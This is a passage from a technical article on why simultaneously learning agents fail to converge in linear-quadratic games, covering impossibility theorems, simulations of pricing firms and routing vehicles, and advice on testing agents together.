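In the saddle game, opponent-aware learning changes the eigenvalues from 3 and −1 to 3 − 10η and −1 − 6η, so the players leave the equilibrium faster, which benefits both. In the earlier variant, which adds 3y² and 3x² to the costs, leaving hurts both players. Gradient play still leaves the equilibrium in this variant, but the equilibrium attracts opponent-aware players if, for example, η = 0.15. Each opponent-aware player takes into account how the other player's choices affect its own cost, which ω leaves out.

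Predicting the other player's response can also make both players worse off. At the symmetric equilibrium of the game with a = 2, each player predicts that if it cuts its own gain, the other will raise theirs. Both therefore cut their gains, and both costs rise. The equilibrium is no longer a fixed point of the learning rule, so the result that zero gradients imply a Nash equilibrium doesn't apply to opponent-aware learners in an LQ game.

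Each player needs the other's cost function, current policy and step size, or good estimates of them. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues obtain this information by training all the agents together in simulation. They add agents called manipulators, which differentiate through the ordinary agents' learning steps and steer those agents towards policies that expose weaknesses in their partners. The ordinary agents maximize only their own reward, and the manipulators are discarded after training. In several cooperative and general-sum environments, this produced more robust and more varied policies than existing methods. But the aim was robustness, so the results aren't evidence of convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

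### Keeping only the part with a potential

In their 2026 paper on metric-gradient projection, Zhang and colleagues remove the rotating part of the joint update. They collect all the agents' updates at many joint policies and look for a single function whose gradient matches these updates as closely as possible on average. The agents then follow that gradient. The method finds the function either by solving a system of linear equations on a graph that connects nearby policies or by training a neural network.

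The function improves steadily along the learning path, so with exact projections and small steps the players can't cycle, but they may stop somewhere that isn't an equilibrium. The paper's bound on how far they are from equilibrium grows with the part of the update that the projection discards. In the circling game, if the samples are spread evenly around the equilibrium, the projection discards the whole update and the players stay where they started.

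Near an equilibrium, with evenly spread samples and the usual measure of distance, the projection replaces Dω with its symmetric part S. If S has only positive eigenvalues, the equilibrium already attracts ordinary gradient learners, by the argument used earlier for zero-sum games. Under these conditions, the projection therefore can't make a repelling equilibrium attract players, but it can make an attracting one repel them. For example, S has a negative eigenvalue at the unequal equilibria of the game with a = 2, so players who follow the projected update leave equilibria that would attract ordinary gradient learners.

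The method requires someone to collect every agent's updates during training, although the agents can act separately afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, where it made training more stable and raised the final rewards. These results support using it as a training aid, but not as a way for independent learners to find a Nash equilibrium.

| Rule | What a player needs besides its own gradient | Equilibrium of the saddle game | Equilibrium of the three-number game |
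|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal speeds | An agreed ratio of speeds | Repels at every ratio | Attracts if player 2 is slow enough |
| Symplectic gradient adjustment | The other player's gradient and how it responds | Repels | Attracts if λ is large enough |
| Opponent-learning awareness | The other player's cost, policy and step size | Repels more strongly | Repels |
| Projection, with evenly spread samples | Every player's updates at many joint policies | Repels | Repels |

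### Two impossibility theorems

Can any rule converge if it uses only a player's own cost? Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment doesn't depend on the other players' payoff functions. It may depend on everyone's current strategy and on the player's entire payoff function. Gradient play is uncoupled, whether or not the players' learning rates are equal. Symplectic gradient adjustment and opponent-learning awareness aren't uncoupled, because they use the other players' payoff functions.

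"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" proves that no uncoupled rule guarantees convergence in every game, even among games with only one Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic, continuous-time rules that depend only on the current strategies. It also requires small displacements from the equilibrium to die out exponentially.

In one of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples, each of two players chooses a point in a disc and wants to match a function of the other's choice. Near the centre, this function doubles the other player's position, so gradient play behaves like two copies of the saddle game. Hart and Mas-Colell show that every other uncoupled rule fails too.

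For any position of player 2, there is a game in which that position is player 2's best reply. Player 1's best reply to it then completes the equilibrium, so player 1 must stop there. Player 1's payoff function is the same as in the original game, so an uncoupled rule must also stop at player 1's best reply in the original game. Near the centre, player i's rule therefore has the form J_i(x_i − 2x_j). The eigenvalues of the matrix J_i must have negative real parts, because player i must reach its best reply when the other player doesn't move. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that two rules of this form always repel the players from the centre.

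The theorem doesn't rule out a convergent uncoupled rule designed only for LQ games. It assumes that the rule must work in every game whose payoffs are close to those of the example, and most of these games aren't linear-quadratic. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in some special families, such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own.

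Randomness can also get around the theorem. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, studies players who repeat a one-shot game, experiment at random and remember some past play. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, uncoupled players who remember two periods can almost surely reach one. These are search procedures, though, rather than gradient methods.

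*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers continuous, deterministic, memoryless learning rules that may use every player's payoffs. Players choose probabilities for a finite number of actions. In one two-player game with three actions each, the Nash equilibria form a closed loop, but the space of all strategies has no hole. Milionis and colleagues prove that no such rule can make this loop attract every starting point in the strong sense they require.

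One limitation of this result is that the game is degenerate, meaning its equilibria depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof also requires convergence to be uniform over the whole loop. If each starting point only has to lead to some equilibrium, a rule that picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it converges in every game. Milionis and colleagues extend their result to approximate equilibria, where it holds for a set of games with positive measure, but they again require the rule's long-run states to be exactly the approximate equilibria.

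Moving straight towards an equilibrium requires knowing where it is, and no fast method is known for finding one in finite games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that even a single step is hard to compute for every rule guaranteed to converge. They prove this for two families of rules, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

Neither paper covers LQ games, where the policies are matrices of real numbers. If LQ players shared their cost functions and a model of the system, they could in principle compute an equilibrium together and adopt it. It is still unclear whether they can find one by learning separately.

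### Learners with internal memory

The 2003 theorem assumes that players have no memory. Toonsi and Shamma (2026) drop this assumption in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. In higher-order learning, each player keeps internal variables as well as its current strategy. For example, it might keep a running average of its payoffs and use the difference between the latest payoffs and the average to predict how payoffs will change. Once payoffs stop changing, this difference shrinks to zero, so using it doesn't move the equilibrium.

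They study finite games with an isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every action a positive probability. For almost every such equilibrium, they prove that some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to it from starting points that are close enough. An earlier rule of this kind worked in Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, a three-player game in which each player tries to mismatch the next. The 2003 result therefore depends on the rule being both uncoupled and memoryless. Their result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Milionis and colleagues, which concerns convergence from every starting point in a game whose equilibria aren't isolated.

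Which learning rule works depends on the game. Toonsi and Shamma construct two four-player games with the same payoff matrices and the same equilibrium. In one game the players influence each other around a ring, and in the other they interact in two separate pairs. No higher-order uncoupled rule in their class can make the equilibrium attracting in both games. This is because an attracting equilibrium requires the determinant of the Jacobian, including the memory variables, to have the same sign in each game, and the two determinants have opposite signs.

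To converge to some equilibria, learners also need memory that is unstable by itself. Suppose two players are rewarded when they both choose the same one of two actions. For play that starts near the equilibrium where both choose at random to converge to it, at least one player's memory must contain internal variables that grow without any input. In one of Toonsi and Shamma's examples, a player with such memory ends up always choosing the second action, even though the payoffs are constant and favour the first.

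Their theorems don't cover LQ games, but the same approach works at the symmetric equilibrium of the game with a = 2. Let player 1 follow its ordinary gradient in continuous time, while player 2 keeps one memory variable m and follows

dk_2/ds = 0.5 ω_2 + 0.15 m, dm/ds = ω_2 + 0.1 m,

where ω_2 is player 2's own gradient. Small displacements from the symmetric equilibrium now die out, and player 2 needs no information about player 1's cost while it learns. But whoever chose the numbers 0.5, 0.15 and 0.1 had to know the game Jacobian.

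Without input, m grows at a rate of 0.1. This kind of instability is unavoidable here because stable memory that leaves the equilibrium in place doesn't change the sign of the determinant. In the two published cycling games, the determinant is positive, so stable memory might be enough.

In the game with a = 2, the unstable memory has two drawbacks. If player 1 stops changing its gain, player 2 moves away from its best reply. The rule also makes the two unequal equilibria repelling, although they attract ordinary gradient learners.

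## What does this mean for deploying learning agents together?

An agent that passes every test alone or with partners whose policies stay fixed can still fail to converge once its partners also learn. These tests leave out the interaction between learners, which can turn an equilibrium into a saddle point.

Such a test can be misleading, as the one-variable game with a = 2 shows. If player 2's gain stays at 0.711 and player 1 starts near that value with a step size of 0.05, player 1's error shrinks by a third in every round, and only about 0.03 per cent of it is left after 20 rounds. But if both players learn with this step size, any difference between their gains doubles in 20 rounds. Learning can therefore fail even without a complex system, bad data or large steps.

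In their paper on continuous games, Mazumdar and colleagues warned that developers were deploying learning algorithms in settings where other algorithms were changing the environment. The LQ results are a good reason to test learning agents together, but they don't give a failure rate for such settings. The random search found a saddle in 0 to 25 per cent of games, depending on the parameters, and none of those games modelled a real application. Mazumdar and colleagues call the LQ result a cautionary note and say only that they believe more complex systems have the same problem.

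### Firms that learn without knowing about their rivals

The closest applied evidence comes from a model of competing firms. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (August 2026), Chu, Gao and Zhang study players who ignore that others are learning. Each player sees the common state and its own past actions, but not the other players' actions or costs. The researchers think this plausibly describes many pricing and trading algorithms, because firms often can't observe their competitors and single-agent software is simpler to run.

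Each player keeps its policy fixed for a long period, called an epoch, apart from small random variations that help it learn. It then uses the data from that epoch to fit a linear model of how the next state depends on the current state and its own action. It computes the best policy for this model and uses it in the next epoch. Over time, the epochs get longer and the random variations get smaller.

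The model leaves out the other players, but it still describes the epoch well. When the others follow fixed linear policies, their actions are linear functions of the state, so their effects are included in the estimated state matrix. Player i's estimate approaches M_i = A − Σ_{j≠i} B_jK_j, the matrix it needs to compute its best reply. Each player therefore switches to roughly the best reply to the policies the others have just used, but the others switch too. A firm that checked its model against its own data could find a good fit in every epoch even if the firms' policies never converged.

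These players jump to an approximate best reply instead of taking a small step, so they aren't policy-gradient learners. Their behaviour is evidence about simultaneous learning in linear-quadratic games, but it doesn't test the theorem on gradient play.

Chu and colleagues prove that the players converge to the Nash equilibrium with probability one under a strong stability condition. The condition is that a round of exact best replies, starting from any permitted policies, shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by at least a fixed fraction. This can hold only if the equilibrium is unique. The proof also requires that the state stay stable under every permitted combination of policies and that each player's best policy vary smoothly with its estimated model.

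Even then, convergence can be slow. With the standard single-agent schedule for the random variations and a small enough ζ, the error falls roughly as t^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as long. If ζ is close to 1, the number of updates limits convergence instead, because the epochs keep getting longer. If epochs grow by 10 per cent each time and ζ = 0.99, a tenfold reduction at the guaranteed rate takes about three billion times as long.

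### When best replies overshoot

Chu and colleagues simulated four firms in a market with an unstable equilibrium, which their numerical analysis suggested was the only one. Near this equilibrium, a round of best replies can multiply the firms' distance from it by 1.116. In all 200 runs, the firms kept alternating between two joint policies that were best replies to each other.

The cause differs from that of the cycles in gradient play. The four firms respond to their rivals in the same way, each moving its policy in the opposite direction when the others change theirs. If all four start slightly above their equilibrium policies, their best replies are 1.116 times as far below equilibrium, and the next replies are above it again.

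If each firm moved only nine-tenths of the way to its best reply, each round would multiply the shared error by 0.1 − 0.9 × 1.116, or about −0.90, and the error would shrink toward zero. Smaller updates would therefore make this equilibrium attracting, whereas reducing a shared step size never makes a saddle of gradient play attracting.

By a similar calculation, updating one firm at a time would also work here if each firm first collected an epoch of data on the others' latest policies. The simulations staggered the updates by at most 200 time steps, but each epoch lasted more than 2,000 steps and the last ones lasted tens of millions, so the firms still overshot together.

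Some other simulations had worse failures. In a two-firm market where some permitted policies make the price unstable, the price grew without bound in 52 per cent of runs, and the firms reached equilibrium in the rest. In a two-player game with two locally stable equilibria, 35 of 100 runs diverged, 36 oscillated and only 29 reached an equilibrium. So learners may not find a stable equilibrium even when one exists.

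### A market with sticky prices

The main application is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market determines the price. Here the price adjusts gradually:

p(t+1) = s p(t) + (1 − s)(D − b Σ_i q_i(t)) + noise,

where q_i is firm i's output, D is the price that would prevail if nobody produced anything, b is the effect of output on price, and s measures how sticky the price is. The price is the state, the outputs are the actions, and profits are quadratic, so this is an LQ game.

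Chu and colleagues simulated two firms, one with lower production costs than the other. The equilibrium was stable, with ζ between 0.53 and 0.58, and the firms approached it at about the predicted rate. The table compares the outcomes during learning with those at equilibrium. Total surplus is the firms' profits plus the benefit to consumers, and concentration is the sum of the squared market shares.

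| | Low stickiness (s = 0.2) | High stickiness (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | Below equilibrium | Fluctuates around equilibrium |
| Profits | Below equilibrium for both firms | Below equilibrium for both, with a larger loss for the low-cost firm than at low stickiness |
| Total surplus | Slightly above equilibrium | Persistently below equilibrium |
| Concentration | Above equilibrium | Further above equilibrium |

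The results also suggest that publishing total output can speed up learning. When a regulator did this in the high-stickiness market, each firm could estimate the effect of output on the price from every firm's random variations, not only its own. The firms came within 1 per cent of their equilibrium policies about six times faster, and they lost less profit and surplus while learning.

Publishing output would make each firm's best reply more accurate, but it wouldn't stabilize an unstable equilibrium, because even exact best replies overshoot in the four-firm market.

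The learning method also worked when demand was slightly nonlinear. The firms' outputs, typically between 10 and 30, settled close to equilibrium, with mean squared errors of about 0.14 and 0.05 in the two cases. All these results come from simulations of a simplified market, so they don't show how often real firms' algorithms oscillate.

### Vehicles that learn at the same time

Traffic simulations allow a direct comparison between one learner and several. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 drivers who choose every day between a short route without priority and a slightly longer one with priority. When one learning vehicle replaced a human driver, every algorithm they tested found the best route. When ten learning vehicles replaced ten drivers, only two algorithms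 found it within 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years. Some of the others had trouble with just four learning vehicles.

This shows that a single-agent test can miss a failure of joint learning, but it isn't an example of a repelling equilibrium. When everyone takes the short route, any driver who switches alone arrives later, so learners who start near this equilibrium and take small steps should return to it. The two successful algorithms were also versions of proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method. The failures more likely occurred because each vehicle's rewards kept changing as the others explored.

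A follow-up, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning routing games* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), tested three algorithms on the same two-route network, first with selfish rewards and then with a penalty for delaying other learning vehicles. Without randomness in the traffic, the learning vehicles' average travel times fell from 62–66 seconds to 57–58 with the penalty, and human drivers' times fell from 64–70 seconds to 51–52.

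A similar change works in the one-variable game with a = 2. If each player adds 12 per cent of the other's cost to its own, the symmetric equilibrium changes from a saddle to an attractor. Each player's own cost at that equilibrium also falls, from 1.23 to 1.20.

It is hard to measure how much one agent affects the others. To do this, Psarou and colleagues reran the traffic simulation, removing a different vehicle each time. With ten vehicles and two routes, this could take up to 10,240 extra runs. The method wouldn't work on real roads, because nobody can repeat the same traffic with one vehicle removed.

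*RouteRL* (2025), which describes the simulation software used in these experiments, also reports that learning vehicles can increase human drivers' travel times on a simulated road network in Cologne. These longer travel times are not evidence that learning fails to converge.

### Markets, power grids and language models

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey of how AI agents can fail together, has a section on destabilising dynamics but doesn't cite the LQ result. Its main example of cycling is Q-learning, in which an agent learns the long-run value of each action. A single Q-learner reaches an optimal policy under modest conditions, but several Q-learners with partly conflicting goals can cycle.

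The survey draws cautious conclusions from such results. A cycle is not necessarily dangerous, but it can remove a property that designers rely on. For example, a second-price auction gives each bidder a reason to bid what the item is worth to them. If automated bidders keep adjusting to one another, their bids may never settle at those values, and the auction would then no longer reveal what the item is worth to each bidder.

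The survey's other examples include very different kinds of evidence:

| Setting | What happened | Evidence of unstable learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Two pricing programs on Amazon, 2011 | They reacted to each other until both were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook | Runaway prices observed, but from simple pricing programs |
| US share trading, 6 May 2010 | The market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading algorithms contributed to the crash without causing it | A feedback loop observed, but not one that researchers traced to learning |
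| Populations of language-model agents under selection | Cooperation declined among GPT-4 agents and was volatile among Gemini agents | Changing behaviour observed in simulation, across generations of agents |
| Frontier AI systems, as of early 2025 | The survey knew of no chaotic learning dynamics | Feared |
| Power grids and military systems | The survey names them as places where instability could be dangerous | Feared |

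The LQ result covers continuous control with exact gradients, which is missing from this evidence, but it too comes from a small abstract game. According to the survey, most research on these dynamics uses such games and simple learning algorithms.

### What if the deployed models are frozen?

Many developers freeze a model before releasing it, so it doesn't learn while in use. The agents can't cycle through policies as long as nobody updates their model. But developers often retrain their models on new data from an environment that other agents have helped to shape. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the firms' policies similarly stay essentially fixed during each epoch but oscillate from one epoch to the next.

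Freezing the models can make the problem harder to notice. Suppose two developers in the game with a = 2 each retrain their agent fully against the other's latest release. Near the symmetric equilibrium, any difference between the agents' gains grows by about 11 per cent with each release, so it takes about 23 releases to grow tenfold. Comparing only two consecutive versions would show little change.

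### Is equilibrium worth reaching?

A Nash equilibrium can be a bad outcome. In the two-route network, every driver taking the longer route is also an equilibrium, because nobody can save time by switching alone, but everyone would arrive sooner if they all switched. Psarou and colleagues found that traffic could move from the better equilibrium to the worse one when human drivers also adapted to the learning vehicles. In the game with a = 2, the players avoid the fairer equilibrium and settle at one with a higher total cost.

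Consumers can benefit when firms are away from equilibrium. In the low-stickiness market, both firms earned less during learning than at equilibrium, but total surplus was slightly higher, so consumers must have gained more than the firms lost.

Failing to reach an equilibrium isn't necessarily harmful, but it makes agents harder to assess, because testing their current policies gives little information about policies they may adopt later. The costs they incur while learning also matter, especially in a physical system that some combinations of policies can destabilise.

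Convergence can be harmful too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Klein in which independent learning algorithms learned to collude on prices in simple markets. It also cites evidence that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to collude and raised retail prices. A monitor that checked only whether prices had settled would not detect stable collusion.

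Some proposed remedies for collusion deliberately interfere with learning, and Abada and Lambin reduced collusion this way. Whether agents settle is therefore a separate question from whether the outcome is acceptable. Judging the outcome requires looking at how it affects everyone, including customers and other road users.

### Testing and monitoring agents together

Testing agents while they all learn has the strongest support, from both the LQ theory and the traffic simulations. The tests should use the learning speeds and update schedules planned for deployment, because these can determine whether an equilibrium attracts the agents. They should also include different kinds of learners, because many convergence results assume that all agents learn in the same or similar ways, an assumption that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls unrealistic.

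After training, developers can change each agent's policy slightly and let learning resume. They should change each one by a different random amount, because identical changes would miss a saddle like the one at a = 2. This check follows from the theory of saddles and is easy to run in simulation, but it finds problems only near the policies that developers test.

The test also has to run long enough, because learners can leave an equilibrium so slowly that their policies seem almost constant over a few dozen rounds.

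Developers who monitor only the total cost can miss the problem. In the game with a = 2, if the players' gains move 0.1 in opposite directions from the symmetric equilibrium, one player's cost rises by 19 per cent and the other's falls by 16 per cent, but the total rises by only about 1 per cent. Developers should therefore track each agent's policy and costs separately.

Smaller or staggered updates help only with some kinds of instability. By the calculations above, either would make the equilibrium of the four-firm market attracting, but neither would stabilise the saddle at a = 2. Even if the players in that game take turns switching to their best replies, each full cycle moves them about 22 per cent further from the symmetric equilibrium. The survey suggests that regulators of the most important systems might need to stagger model updates and limit their size and frequency, but it doesn't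 report any tests of such rules.

In one set of simulations, sharing aggregate information sped up convergence to a stable equilibrium. In a real market, the same information might also help firms detect when a cartel member is undercutting the others, so a regulator would have to weigh faster learning against easier collusion.

If learning doesn't converge, the operators can stop it and hold the policies fixed. The survey proposes enforced pauses and a return to earlier strategies when a system crosses certain thresholds, citing the temporary halt in trading during the 2010 crash as a precedent. That halt supports pausing a fast-moving market, but it doesn't show which learned policies are safe to keep.

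Operators who restore earlier policies need to choose ones that worked together. In the game with a = 2, a gain of 1/4 is safe when the other player's gain is 5/4, but not if both players use 1/4. In an LQ system with a known model, operators can check the eigenvalues of the closed-loop matrix before fixing the policies. They may also need an agreement not to resume learning, because away from equilibrium at least one player can lower its own cost by changing its policy.
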